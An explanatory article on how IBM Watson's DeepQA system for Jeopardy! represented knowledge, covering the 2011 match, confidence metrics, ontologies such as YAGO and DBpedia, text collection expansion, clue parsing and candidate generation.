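# Knowledge representation in IBM Watson's DeepQA and the role of ontologies in question answering

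## What did Watson have to do, and what is an ontology?

Watson is a question-answering system that IBM Research developed to play *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz show. In February 2011 it beat the two most successful contestants in the show's history. It ran on DeepQA, a general question-answering architecture that IBM's researchers designed during the project and also applied to other kinds of question. DeepQA generates many possible answers to a question, gathers evidence for and against each one, and uses machine learning to estimate from that evidence how likely each answer is to be right. Much of Watson's evidence came from ordinary text, such as encyclopedias and newspaper articles. Some of it came from ontologies, which are formal descriptions, usable by a program for reasoning, of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them.

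### The game and the 2011 match

In *Jeopardy!*, the host reads out a clue in the form of a statement, and a contestant replies with a question. For example, a clue that begins "This drug has been shown to relieve the symptoms of ADD" calls for the reply "What is Ritalin?" This reversal is trivial for a program to handle, so IBM's researchers call the clue the question and the reply the answer.

Three contestants compete over a board of thirty clues, in six categories of five. According to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), contestants may press their buzzers only when a light comes on after the host finishes reading the clue. Anyone who presses too early is locked out for half a second. The first contestant to buzz in answers. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, while a wrong answer subtracts it and reopens the clue to the other two.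 Each game has three hidden clues called Daily Doubles, on which the contestant who picks the clue must bet and answer. Everyone bets on the single clue of the last round, Final Jeopardy.

The penalty makes it important to know when to stay silent. If a contestant has probability p of being right on a clue worth v dollars, the expected gain from answering is (2p − 1) × v, which is negative whenever p is below one half. In real play, Watson's decision to buzz also took account of the state of the game. Watson therefore needed a trustworthy estimate of p for its best answer by the time the host finished reading the clue. Ferrucci and colleagues put the reading time at one to six seconds, with an average of about three. The system also had to be self-contained, with no web search during play. IBM and the show's producers excluded clues that depended on pictures or sound, and categories that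 the host has to explain aloud.

Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row in 2004, and Brad Rutter, who held the record for prize money. They played two games over three broadcasts, from 14 to 16 February 2011. Watson won the first game with $35,734 to Rutter's $10,400 and Jennings's $4,800, according to TV Insider's *On ‘Jeopardy!’ 15 Years Ago, IBM’s Supercomputer Watson Beat Ken Jennings*. Jennings led for most of the second, and the result was still open when Final Jeopardy began. PBS's *Watson Wins* (2011) reported final totals of $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

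Watson's best-known mistake concerned the type of answer a clue required. The first game's Final Jeopardy clue, in the category "US Cities", described a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both human contestants answered Chicago. Watson answered Toronto, followed by a string of question marks that signalled low confidence. On an ordinary clue it could have chosen not to buzz in, but Final Jeopardy requires an answer.

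Two games are weak evidence of how good a question-answering system is, because bets on a few clues or fast reflexes can decide a game. Oberman (2011), in *Computer creams human 'Jeopardy!' champs*, wrote that Watson prevailed by beating its opponents to the buzzer again and again. Ferrucci and colleagues had pointed out the statistical weakness of so few games before the match, and they judged their progress on large sets of past clues that the system had not seen.

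### Accuracy, confidence and P@70

Those tests use two measures. *Percent answered* is the share of questions the system chooses to answer, and *precision* is the share of those answers that are right. The system gives its best answer a confidence score and answers only when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of answers and, if the scores reliably predict which answers are right, increases precision. *Accuracy* is the precision of a system that has to answer every question.

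Two systems with equal accuracy can perform very differently on *Jeopardy!* Ferrucci and colleagues imagine two systems that each get 40% of all questions right. One has perfect confidence estimates, so every question it would get right ranks above every question it would get wrong. If it answers only the half it is most confident about, it gets 40 out of every 50 right, a precision of 80%. The other system's confidence scores are uninformative, so its precision is 40% however few questions it answers, and it would lose money on the show.

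The team came to use a single figure, precision at 70% answered (P@70), which is the share of right answers among the 70% of questions on which the system is most confident. *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing* (Welty, Murdock and colleagues, 2012) gives the target as 85%. The 2010 overview had stated it more loosely, as roughly 70% of questions at better than 80% precision. To reach 85%, a system must answer at least 0.70 × 0.85, or about 60%, of all questions correctly, however good its confidence estimates are. The version of Watson that played on television had an accuracy of 71% and a P@70 above 85%. With uninformative confidence scores its P@70 would also have been 71%, so the difference came from its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

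IBM's researchers based the target on human play. They analysed nearly 2,000 past games and plotted each winner's precision against the share of clues answered. Winners typically answered 40 to 50% of the clues and got 85 to 95% of those right. Jennings, in his winning streak, averaged 62% at a precision of 92%. The human and machine figures are not quite comparable, because a human winner's share counts only the clues on which that player beat two rivals to the buzzer, while the system's curve involves no rivals. A contestant has to be ready to answer many more clues than the buzzer will allow, which is presumably why the team aimed for 70% when winners typically answered less than half.

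### Ontologies, types and triples

In an ontology, a *type* (also called a class) is a kind of thing, such as city, and an *instance* is a particular thing of that kind, such as Beijing. The usual way to store facts about them is the *triple*, a statement with a subject, a relation and an object. A database of such statements is a *triple store*. Here is a very small one, with two statements about types mixed in among the facts:

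| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing | is an instance of | city |
| Sydney | is an instance of | city |
| city | is a subtype of | place |
| place | shares no members with | person |
| Beijing | lies in | Asia |
| Sydney | lies in | Australia |

The third row is an example of *subsumption*, meaning that every member of one type also belongs to a broader type. A program can combine it with the first row to conclude that Beijing is a place, without anyone having written that down. The fourth row is an example of *disjointness*, meaning that two types have no members in common. With this row, the program can also conclude that Beijing is not a person. A system looking for a person then has a reason to lower the score of "Beijing" if it comes up as a *candidate answer*, a string that the system considers and scores as a possible answer.

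Disjointness matters because a plain list of facts rarely supports a negative conclusion. The first three rows don't rule out that Beijing is also a person, and a missing fact may only mean that nobody entered it. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate Watson's geographic reasoning with a question that asks for an Asian city. Beijing and Sydney both have the right type, and location separates them. Disjointness statements are easy to get wrong, however. For example, adding a rule to the table that no city lies on two continents would be a mistake, because Istanbul lies in both Europe and Asia.

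English also uses "is a" for two relations that ontologies have to distinguish. "Beijing is a city" relates an instance to a type (membership), while "a city is a place" relates a type to a broader type (subsumption). An instance of a type is also an instance of any broader type, so Beijing is a place. Membership is not transitive, however. Beijing is a city and city is a type, but Beijing is not a type. Natural-language clues don't mark this difference, and their answers may be individuals or types, such as a breed of dog, so a system that checks answers against an ontology has to accept both.

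Four public resources come up repeatedly in accounts of Watson:

- DBpedia is a database of facts that programs extract from Wikipedia, mainly from the "infoboxes" that summarise an article in a panel at the side. Each entity in it corresponds to a Wikipedia article.
- YAGO is a large type hierarchy, which its makers built semi-automatically from Wikipedia, WordNet and the analysis of text. DBpedia's entities carried YAGO types, so Watson could use the two together.
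- Freebase was a database of facts that a community of contributors built. The Watson team used its list of relations to analyse what *Jeopardy!* clues are about.
- WordNet is a dictionary of English word senses with links between them by meaning, including links from narrower senses to broader ones.

The YAGO of Watson's time differs from the current one. YAGO 4 took its facts from Wikidata, a collaborative database, and replaced the WordNet upper levels with the types of schema.org, an industry vocabulary for marking up web pages. It did so because, according to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), Wikidata's many contributors had left its own hierarchy so cluttered that Paris sat under 60 classes, including "object" and "whole". The clean-up also discarded a good deal of useful detail. *YAGO 4.5* (Suchanek, Chen and colleagues, 2023) restored a large part of the Wikidata hierarchy while keeping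 the result logically consistent and types separate from instances.

### Type-and-generate

Question-answering systems used types long before Watson, though more rigidly. The usual method, *type-and-generate*, first determines the type of the answer and then considers only candidates of that type. It commonly relied on *predictive annotation*, in which a program marks every phrase in a text collection that seems to belong to one of a fixed set of types, before receiving any questions.

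*Ranking suspected answers to natural language questions using predictive annotation* (Radev, Prager and Samn, 2000) describes an early version built at IBM. It had about twenty types, such as place, person, duration and money. Pattern-matching rules labeled the text, marking "for 5 centuries" as a duration, for example. About 200 templates did the same for questions. A question beginning "Where" became a search for the place label, and "How long" became a search for a length or a duration. This fixed a weakness of keyword search, since a passage that says where something happened is unlikely to contain the word "where". The search engine then looked for short passages in which the label and the question's other words occurred close together, and it gave the label four times the weight of an ordinary word.

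A second program ranked the marked phrases in the ten best passages by a weighted sum of seven features. For a question about who wrote *The Iron Lady: A Biography of Margaret Thatcher*, the system looked for people and names. One passage contained three phrases of a suitable type: the book's title, its author Hugo Young, and Thatcher. The program ranked Young first. It penalised Thatcher heavily because her name already appears in the question. On 198 questions in the evaluation at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests sponsored by the US government, the system ranked a correct 50-character extract first for 49 questions and second to fifth for another 39.

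TREC questions mostly asked who, where or when, while *Jeopardy!* clues are longer and often playful. Before building anything new, IBM tested how well existing systems handled these clues. Its own system, PIQUANT, which a four-person team had developed over six years, ranked among the top three to five at TREC, with an accuracy of about 33%. The researchers spent four weeks adapting it and ran it on 500 random clues from the previous fifteen years of the show. It answered 13% of them correctly. On the 5% of clues where its confidence was highest, its precision was 47%. The text collection contained the answers to more than 90% of the clues, so missing material was not the main problem.

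A second test used OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. It had answered 45% of a set of TREC questions correctly using live web search. On *Jeopardy!* clues it stayed below 15%, and its confidence scores were too unreliable for choosing which clues to answer. Ferrucci and colleagues grant that more tuning would have improved both systems, but they limited it deliberately so that the baselines would not become projects of their own. The gap to an 85% P@70 is so wide that tuning alone seems unlikely to have closed it.

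Welty and colleagues explain that type-and-generate was a poor fit partly because its types covered too few questions. A clue's *lexical answer type*, or LAT, is the word in it that indicates the kind of answer wanted, before any interpretation. In a chess clue whose answer is castling, the LAT is "maneuver", and in a clue about *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, it is "scarefest". In a sample of 20,000 clues, Ferrucci and colleagues found 2,500 different LATs, and the 200 most common accounted for less than half of the clues. (Welty and colleagues put the number of distinct type words at about 5,000.) By then IBM's annotator recognised over 100 types, one of the largest sets in the field, but these covered fewer than half the questions. Adding types by hand would not have closed the gap, because about one question in eight in fresh data had a type word that had not appeared before.

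Errors also compound. The system must recognise the type in the question and must have labelled the right answer with that type in the text. If either step fails, it cannot answer correctly. IBM estimated that each step succeeded about 70% of the time for the types it covered, so the system could answer at most 49% (0.7 × 0.7) of the questions with those types. Fewer than half of all questions had them, so the overall ceiling was less than a quarter. PIQUANT's 13% is well below that, so types were probably only part of its difficulty.

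### The stages of DeepQA

In late 2007 the team replaced this pipeline with DeepQA, which puts off the decision about type. The team also gave up on translating each clue into formal logic and deducing the answer. The clues are too irregular for that, and David Ferrucci, who led the project, later wrote that there was "no way to map those clues to axioms". The castling clue shows how DeepQA works. Before the game, the team gathers the text and databases the system will use. When the clue arrives, *question analysis* parses it, detects relations between the things it mentions, and picks out "maneuver" as the LAT. *Hypothesis generation* then searches the text and the triple stores and extracts several hundred candidate answers. This search is deliberately loose, because a right answer missed here cannot be recovered later. A quick round of scoring, the *soft filter*, selects about a hundred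 candidates. For each of these the system retrieves further evidence, such as passages that contain both "castling" and the words of the clue, and *evidence scoring* applies more than fifty programs to it. Some compare wording, some check dates or geography, and some measure how well the candidate fits the LAT, by a method the team called type coercion (TyCor). *Final merging and ranking* combines variants of one answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and weights the scores by how reliable they proved in training on past clues. It produces a ranked list with a confidence for each answer, and the top confidence helps determine whether Watson buzzes. The process took about two hours per clue on a single processor and about three seconds on the 2,880 processor cores that IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* lists for the machine in the match.

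## What knowledge did Watson hold, and in what forms?

Most of the knowledge that IBM loaded onto Watson before the game was ordinary text. The rest included statistics that programs extracted from text, ontologies, a few short lists that the researchers wrote by hand, and Wikipedia's categories, which volunteers add as they see fit. According to *Structured data and inference in DeepQA* (Kalyanpur and colleagues, 2012), most of the evidence analysis used documents, and the components that used databases and ontologies typically covered a narrower range of questions.

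### Encyclopedias, dictionaries, news and books

The text collection began with Wikipedia. *Textual resource acquisition and engineering* (Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues, 2012) describes the test behind that choice, which found that more than 95% of the answers to 3,500 random clues were titles of Wikipedia articles. The exceptions included answers with several parts ("Indiana, Wisconsin, and Ohio"), made-up phrases from puzzle categories, and actions such as getting a dog to heel. An article with the right title may still lack the facts in the clue, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on the share of clues Wikipedia could answer than an estimate of that share. The team used a snapshot from August 2010, which held 3.5 million articles and 13 GB of text.

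When Watson searched only Wikipedia, its candidates included the right answer for 77.1% of the test clues, and it answered 59.0% correctly. It therefore missed almost a quarter of the clues before the main scoring began. Early in the project, the researchers examined such failures and found that many clues asked for a word given its definition, or involved quotations, Bible trivia, or the plots of books and films. They added the volunteer-written dictionary Wiktionary, its sister site Wikiquote, several editions of the Bible, and popular books from Project Gutenberg, a free electronic library. They later added more encyclopedias, dictionaries and newswire articles to fill in individual facts. To test a new collection, the team ran the same clues with and without it, and kept it only if it brought more right answers into the candidate list than it crowded out.

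The form of a text also mattered. An encyclopedia article or dictionary entry has a title that names a thing and a body that describes it, so if a clue matches the body, the title is a good guess at the answer. Newspaper articles, with headlines such as "Mandela visits Philippines in first Asian tour", don't have this form, and neither do plays, so the team rearranged some texts. They turned Shakespeare's works into three overlapping sets of documents: one with the playwright's name as every title, one with the name of each work, and one with each character's lines under that character's name. A clue that quotes a speech could then lead to the author, the play or the speaker, depending on what it asks for.

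Dictionaries needed smaller changes. Wiktionary had separate entries for "program" and "programme" with differently worded definitions, so the team merged such pairs. They also rewrote definitions as full sentences, turning "A set of structured activities" into "A program is a set of structured activities". Some of Watson's scoring programs compare the grammar of a clue with that of a passage, and they work best when the candidate answer and its description are in the same sentence.

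### Expanding the text from the web

Encyclopedias tend to state a fact once, in one wording, and a clue may use quite different words. The web has plenty of rewordings, but it is too large to search in three seconds and too noisy to add wholesale. Chu-Carroll and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on TREC questions, in which a crawl of the web had to exceed 50 GB before it did better than a 3 GB reference collection, and performance fell again beyond about 500 GB. IBM's solution was an automatic procedure that took from the web only passages about topics already in the collection. It had four steps:

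1. Choose *seed documents* and find related pages. The seeds were the 300,000 Wikipedia articles with the most links from other articles, the 100,000 most common entries in Wiktionary, and several smaller encyclopedias. For each one, the program sent the title to Yahoo's search engine and downloaded up to 100 pages.
2. Cut the pages into *text nuggets*, which are single paragraphs, list items or table cells. A nugget can be as short as "born: 1968".
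3. Score each nugget for its relevance to the seed. A statistical model compared the nugget's vocabulary with the seed's, and also used the page's search rank, the nugget's length and the same features of its neighbours, because relevant passages tend to sit together. The researchers trained the model on nuggets for just 15 Wikipedia articles, which they had labelled by hand as relevant or irrelevant.
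4. Merge the best nuggets into a new document on the same topic. The program dropped any nugget that scored too low or whose keywords all appeared already in the seed or a better nugget, and it capped the total length.

One TREC question that benefited asks for the rare neurological disease whose symptoms include tics, swearing, grunts and shouts. The new document on Tourette syndrome contained a nugget from one web page that described a "rare neurological disease" with tics and a nugget from another that mentioned swearing, grunting and shouting. Together they covered nearly all the words of the question, and Watson answered it correctly. The procedure also let in errors, such as a passage in the document on the novelist Aldous Huxley that was mostly about his grandfather, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley.

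To measure the effect, Chu-Carroll and colleagues ran the same version of Watson with three different text collections on 3,508 unseen clues from 66 games. They left out audiovisual clues and puzzles with made-up answers. The approximate figures in this table, and the last row, follow from the gains they report:

| Text collection | Size | Right answer among candidates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
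| Wikipedia only | 13 GB | 77.1% | 59.0% |
| With the added and rearranged sources | about 25 GB | 84.7% | about 67% |
| With web expansion as well | 59 GB | 87.5% | 70.4% |

The extra text also improved the ranking of candidates, because it gave the scoring programs more passages about them to use as evidence. When the right answer was among the candidates, Watson put it first 76.5% of the time with Wikipedia alone, 78.7% with the added sources and about 80% with the full collection.

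The 3 or 4 points in the table for web expansion understate its potential effect, because the measured gain depends on the order of the steps. When the team expanded Wikipedia without adding any other sources, the results were about as good as in the second row. Much of the gain from the hand-picked collections therefore overlapped with the gain from automatic expansion. The first row also doesn't show how well Watson could do with Wikipedia alone, because the scoring programs had access to other resources throughout.

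### Wikipedia's links, categories and lists

Wikipedia contains a good deal of loose structure as well as prose. Each link pairs some words in an article with the page they lead to, so a program can estimate what a name usually refers to by counting where links with that name lead across the whole encyclopedia. Redirects, which send a reader from one title to another, supply alternative names. Kalyanpur, Murdock and colleagues (2011), in *Leveraging Community-Built Knowledge for Type Coercion in Question Answering*, found redirects generally reliable, though the one for the character Eliza Doolittle led to the play *Pygmalion*, which would cause a program that followed it to mistake a character for a play.

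Wikipedia's categories and lists are closer to an ontology. A category is a label that volunteers attach to an article, such as one for companies established in 1896, and anyone can invent a new one. A list collects articles under a heading like "List of Argentinean Nobel Prize Winners". Both describe things in the mixed, specific way that clue writers do, so they helped with answer types too unusual for a formal hierarchy. Wikipedia also places categories inside other categories, but the team ignored this structure because they found it too unreliable. They treated each category name as an English phrase and looked mainly at its head word, such as "winners" in the heading above.

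The researchers extracted two more kinds of type information from Wikipedia articles. One came from an article's first sentence, which normally says what the subject is, as in "Tom Hanks is an American actor, producer, writer, and director." The other was the pronouns used most often in articles about a person, which let Watson give a man a lower score when a clue asked for a woman.

### PRISMATIC: knowledge from counting

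PRISMATIC stores more than a billion *frames*, each recording which words fill which grammatical roles in a piece of text. Ferrucci's slides on the project list ClueWeb, a large web crawl for research, as a source.

The sentence "Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794" illustrates the method. A parser first identifies "patent" as the verb, Whitney as the subject, the cotton gin as the object, and "in 1794" as a prepositional phrase. The program then cuts the result into smaller frames, such as subject–verb–object (Whitney, patent, cotton gin) and subject–verb–preposition–object (Whitney, patent, in, 1794), because short pieces of sentences recur while whole sentences rarely do. Next, it counts the frames over the entire collection, including how many have "patent" as their verb and how often Whitney is its subject. Finally, it generalises from particular names to kinds of thing. If the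 subjects of "patent" are mostly inventors and the objects mostly inventions, the counts support the statement that inventors patent inventions.

The slides give that statement a score of 0.8, "People earn degrees at schools" 0.9 and "Officials submit resignations" 0.7. These numbers are probably illustrative, since the score for people sinking 8-balls is 0.3 in Ferrucci's version and 0.5 in a later IBM version. Such knowledge could still help with a clue written as if by Abraham Lincoln, in which Secretary Chase has just "submitted this" to him for the third time. The answer is "his resignation". The clue has no word giving the answer's type, and a frame about what officials submit is one of the few kinds of evidence that point to the answer.

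Another clue asks for the "liquid" that cushions a cell's nucleus. The answer is cytoplasm, which a passage in Watson's collection called a fluid. WordNet did not make clear whether a fluid counts as a liquid. PRISMATIC-style counting gave a score of 0.6 to "fluid is a liquid" and 0.5 to "liquid is a fluid". The first statement is strictly false, because gases are fluids too, but it reasonably describes how people use the words, which was what the clue required.

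PRISMATIC's developers accepted that formal knowledge is easier to reason with, but objected that extracting it from text on every subject is difficult and resource-intensive. They argued that simple grammatical facts are easy to collect and that much of their meaning can be recovered by counting them. But the counts reflect what people write, which may not be true, and provide little information about things that few people mention.

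Watson used the store in several of its scoring programs. One, which Welty and colleagues describe, counted how often text directly stated that a candidate was an instance of the clue's type word. Watson also used the store, along with Wikipedia's links and a collection of short word sequences, to measure how closely two concepts are related. *Identifying implicit relationships* (Chu-Carroll, Brown and colleagues, 2012) explains the method, called *spreading activation*. Starting from one concept, the program takes the *f* most closely related ones, then does the same for each of those, down to a depth of *d*. With *f* = 5 and *d* = 2, it reaches at most 5 + 25 = 30 concepts. Such links matter when a clue leaves out the thing that connects its parts. One clue asks who, after searchers found George Mallory's body, insisted to the press that he himself had been first. To answer Edmund Hillary,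 a program has to connect Mallory to Mount Everest.

### WordNet, DBpedia, YAGO and Freebase

WordNet is more formal because its entries are word senses, with one for "plant" as a living organism and another for "plant" as a factory. Watson used it mainly to compare type words, for instance to establish that one is a synonym or a narrower term of another. It covers biological classification well but includes relatively few individual people and places, so it could rarely confirm a candidate's type by itself.

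DBpedia turns the Wikipedia page on IBM into an entity and stores the company's infobox facts as triples. The largest set of types for these entities came from YAGO, which had more than 100,000. Many YAGO types began as Wikipedia categories, such as CompaniesEstablishedIn1896. These specific types fall under general ones like company, which are identified by the number of a WordNet sense. This links a category written by Wikipedia volunteers to a specific meaning of a word, and it let a program move from "established in 1896" up to "company" and compare that with a clue.

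DBpedia and YAGO were most useful for checking types, while geographical data helped test whether a place lay where a clue required. *Semantic Web Technology in Watson* (2011), the description of a conference tutorial, adds GeoNames, a database of places, to the sources that Watson used to generate and score candidates. Freebase played a smaller part. Ferrucci and colleagues sorted clues by Freebase relations, such as the one between a film and its director, and found that the clues were spread across many relations, which is one reason Watson could rarely look answers up.

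### What the team wrote by hand

The hand-built resources were small, and most corrected or extended something that already existed. YAGO, for instance, had no disjointness statements, so nothing in it ruled out a country also being a person. It had more than 100,000 types, too many to write a statement for every relevant pair, so Kalyanpur and colleagues wrote about 200, all between prominent types near the top of the hierarchy. If person and geopolitical entity share no members, then no subtype of one can share a member with a subtype of the other, so musician and country are also disjoint. This inference produced more than 100,000 disjoint pairs.

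The team also compiled complete lists for the 50 most frequent type words that have a fixed set of members, such as "country" and "US state". If a candidate was missing from the list, Watson could count that against it. The lists had limits, because a clue might use "country" for Gondor, the kingdom in *The Lord of the Rings*. A separate file recorded how *Jeopardy!* uses ambiguous words. "Star", for example, meant a film star about 75% of the time and an object in the sky otherwise. Watson also had structured descriptions of countries and US presidents. The team kept the older annotator, with its 100 or so types and its large, manually written lists and patterns, as one more scoring program.

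### No common ontology

These sources classify the world in different ways. "Company" is a numbered meaning in WordNet, a type in YAGO, and part of a phrase in a Wikipedia category. IBM used many sources without the standard step of *ontology alignment*, which means working out which types in one system correspond to which in another and resolving the contradictions, so that a program can treat them all as one. Welty and colleagues write that most question-answering systems avoided using several sources because their builders thought alignment was necessary. In Watson, each component mapped the clue's type word to its own types and returned a score, which was the only thing the components had to have in common.

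In slides from 2011, IBM wrote, "We do NOT try to build a formal model of the world". In his slides, Ferrucci argues that large hand-crafted models are too slow to build, too narrow and too brittle, and that they reflect their makers' biases. Type words were too varied for a fixed list of answer types to cover, and a master ontology would have been incomplete for the same reason. IBM also had a business motive, since it wanted technology that could use existing text and databases without someone preparing knowledge for each new task.

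Speed of development was a further reason. A researcher who had a new source, or an old program with its own types, could add it and measure the effect without first agreeing on a shared vocabulary. In 2008 the team added the type-recognising components of both PIQUANT and OpenEphyra to DeepQA to answer TREC questions. The work took only a few weeks, and nobody had to reconcile the two programs' different type systems.

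The first drawback was repeated work. Each source needed its own way of matching a candidate's name to an entry and a type word to a type, and Welty and colleagues call name matching the most error-prone step in using such a source. A correction in one component did not automatically carry over to another. For example, the component that used YAGO relied on a file that settled the meaning of "star", but the components that used Wikipedia's categories and lists used the type word unchanged.

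Contradictions also remained in the system. Suppose one source lists the tomato as a fruit and another as a vegetable. If a clue asks for either, the answer "tomato" will get support from one source and perhaps opposition from the other, and the final ranking has to weigh the two. Keeping both is sometimes an advantage, because clue writers are inconsistent too. But Watson had no step for deciding which source was wrong and correcting it, and it could not easily combine a fact from one source with a rule from another in a single deduction.

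DBpedia, YAGO's types, the categories and many of the lists all attach to Wikipedia articles, so Watson had a shared set of names for individual things, though not a shared set of types. Three of its type-checking components could therefore use the same procedure for matching names. But these sources can also share mistakes. If a program picks the wrong article for a candidate, the infobox, the categories and the lists may all give the same type for the wrong thing, and three scores that look like independent support come from a single error.

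## How did Watson find candidate answers, and why could it rarely look them up?

Watson's sources shared no ontology, so it had no single formal language for translating clues. Instead, it searched its text and databases in several ways at once, using the words of the clue, and evaluated the results afterwards. For a small share of clues, it could also turn part of the wording into a database query and retrieve an answer directly.

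### Reading the clue

In the category "MOVIE-'ING'", one clue was that Robert Redford and Paul Newman starred in "this depression-era grifter flick", and the answer was *The Sting*. Watson first analyzed a clue with a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. Its parser, English Slot Grammar, produced a tree in which each word is attached to the word it modifies and labeled with its role. In this clue, Redford and Newman are the subjects of "starred", and "flick" belongs to the phrase that begins with "in". A second program simplified the tree by dropping words that rarely matter, such as auxiliary verbs, and giving active and passive sentences the same structure.

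McCord, Murdock and Boguraev (2012), in *Deep parsing in Watson*, tested the parser on 100 segments of clue text. It put 92% of the words in the right place in the parse tree with the right part of speech. It parsed another set of 6,712 segments in 17 seconds, about a hundredth of the time a widely used statistical parser needed on the same machine. The speed mattered because Watson had to analyse passages as well as the clue within a few seconds.

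Watson then looked for the *focus*, the part of the clue that the answer replaces. For example, replacing "this depression-era grifter flick" with *The Sting* turns the clue into a true statement. Watson used rules to find the focus, mainly by looking for pronouns and for phrases with "this" or "these". The main noun of the focus, here "flick", is usually the lexical answer type (LAT), which Watson later used to judge whether a candidate was the right kind of thing.

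The LAT can also come from the clue's category. One clue in the category "Poets & Poetry" is about a man who worked in a bank in the Yukon. Its focus is "he", and the category supplies the LAT, "poet". About 12% of clues have no explicit type word, according to Ferrucci and colleagues. One of their examples describes a kind of embroidery with a harsh-sounding name (crewel) and refers to the answer only as "it".

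Finally, Watson looked for relations between the focus and the names in the clue. The clue about *The Sting* has two: actorIn(Robert Redford, flick) and actorIn(Paul Newman, flick).

### A rule for authorship

Watson detected such relations with hand-written rules that match patterns in the parse. Lally and Fodor (2011), in *Natural Language Processing With Prolog in the IBM Watson System*, explain the method with the Yukon clue, whose bank clerk went on to publish *Songs of a Sourdough* in 1907. A program first converts the parse into facts in Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer searches for ways to satisfy them. A rule for authorship, in a slightly simpler form than theirs, looks like this:

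```
authorOf(A, W) :-
    subject(V, A),
    object(V, W),
    writingVerb(V),
    possibleAuthor(A),
    possibleWork(W).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", the commas mean "and", and the capital letters are variables. A is the author of W if some verb V has A as its subject and W as its object, V is a verb such as "write" or "publish", A is a plausible author, and W is a plausible work. In the clue, "he" fills A, "published" fills V and the book's title fills W, so the program records that "he" is the author of *Songs of a Sourdough*.

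Suppose a search then finds a passage containing "Songs of a Sourdough by Robert W. Service". The rule does not apply because this phrase has no verb. Another authorOf rule covers a work followed by "by" and a name, and it produces the fact that Service is the author of the book. The two facts are the same except that one has "he" and the other has Service, which counts as evidence that Service is the answer.

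Parsing reduces the number of rules needed. McCord and colleagues list eighteen clues that express authorship with verbs such as "penned" and "composed" and phrases such as "playwright of". A pattern based on word order would miss many of them. In one clue, eleven words separate Robert Louis Stevenson's name from the verb "wrote". One rule applied to the simplified parse covers the first fourteen clues, and a second, for phrases like "author of", covers the other four.

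### Clues with more than one part

Some clues combine facts that are unlikely to appear together in any one document. One *Final Jeopardy* clue describes Benedict Arnold as a man who died in 1801 and whose life story appeared on an A&E Biography DVD titled "Triumph and Treason". Kalyanpur, Patwardhan and colleagues call this a *parallel* clue because each part describes the answer independently (*Fact-based question decomposition in DeepQA*, 2012). Their program splits the clue in two, gives each part to Watson as a separate question, and looks for an answer that does well on both.

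But "This man who died in 1801" fits many people. To narrow it, the program copies the names and dates from the other part of the clue into the category, which Watson weighs less heavily than the clue itself. Without this step, splitting clues hardly improved on the original system. A statistical model then combines the answers to the parts with Watson's answer to the whole clue, because the rules sometimes split clues that should be kept whole.

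In a *nested* clue, Watson has to answer one part before it can answer the other. An example describes a 1983 movie about a kidnapping, in which Daniel J. Travanti played the man who would later host "this series". The program handles it as follows:

1. It looks for noun phrases that begin with words like "a" or "the", since these often stand for something with a name. It turns "a 1983 movie" into "this 1983 movie" and asks Watson the resulting question.
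2. Watson answers *Adam*, the title of the film.
3. The program puts *Adam* into the original clue and asks again. Watson answers *America's Most Wanted* with a confidence of 0.96.
4. The program multiplies the confidences of the two answers and keeps the new answer only if the product is higher than Watson's confidence in its first answer to the whole clue.

The method generates some useless questions. "A kidnapping" also begins with "a", so the program generated a question about which kidnapping the clue meant, and Watson answered "children" with a confidence of 0.1. An answer with such low confidence is unlikely to affect the result.

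On 1,269 unseen *Final Jeopardy* clues, the two methods together raised Watson's accuracy by 1.4 percentage points from about 51%. Watson correctly answered 23 clues it had previously missed, but missed 5 it had previously answered correctly. The rules found parallel parts in 47% of the clues, but splitting helped less often than that share would suggest. Watson already did better on those clues than on the rest, since several facts about one answer give an ordinary search more to match.

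Clues in puzzle categories need splitting too. In "Rhyme Time", for instance, the answer to a clue about where Pelé stores his ball is "soccer locker". Puzzles make up only 2–3% of clues, but they usually fill a whole category, so a system that can't solve them may lose five clues at once.

### Searching for candidates

To search its text, Watson turned the clue into a list of weighted terms. For the clue about *The Sting*, the two actors' names had a weight of 2 because they take part in detected relations, "flick" had 1.5, and the other terms had the ordinary weight of 1. Watson also ran a second query containing only the LAT and its modifiers, "depression era grifter flick", because such a phrase sometimes identifies the answer by itself, as "first 20th century US president" does.

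Chu-Carroll, Fan and colleagues (2012), in *Finding needles in the haystack*, studied how clues relate to the titles of the documents that answer them, and based three kinds of search on what they found:

- **The answer is the title.** One clue describes a country singer who went to prison for robbery and received a pardon from Ronald Reagan in 1972. Wikipedia's article on Merle Haggard covers all of this, so *document search* looks for whole documents that match the clue and proposes their titles. It returned the 50 best long documents and the 5 best short ones, from separate indexes, because long articles otherwise crowded out dictionary entries.
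- **The title is in the clue.** A clue about the country that made Aleksander Kwasniewski president in 1995 names the article that contains the answer, Poland. Watson therefore searched for passages within the articles whose titles appear in the clue.
- **The answer is in a document about something else.** For these clues, Watson searched for passages in its whole text collection. It took five from each of two search engines, which worked better than taking ten from either.

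Watson had to pick candidate answers out of passages that might each mention dozens of things. The older method was to extract phrases of the expected type. The team tried a broader version that accepted any phrase IBM's earlier type recogniser could label, but it still missed too many right answers. Watson relied mainly on Wikipedia instead. A phrase in a passage became a candidate if it was the title of a Wikipedia article or the text of a link in the article the passage came from. In a passage about Neapolitan pizza, this picks out "Mount Vesuvius" and "water buffalo" but not "ingredients", and Watson doesn't first have to decide what kind of thing is wanted. Chu-Carroll and Fan (2011), in *Leveraging Wikipedia Characteristics for Search and Candidate Generation in Question Answering*, recommend this approach for any subject that lacks a reliable type recogniser.

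The links also distinguished between things with the same name. "Naomi" is both a figure in the Bible and a German electronic duo, and the linked page shows which one a passage refers to. Watson stored this information with the candidate so that later programs didn't have to guess.

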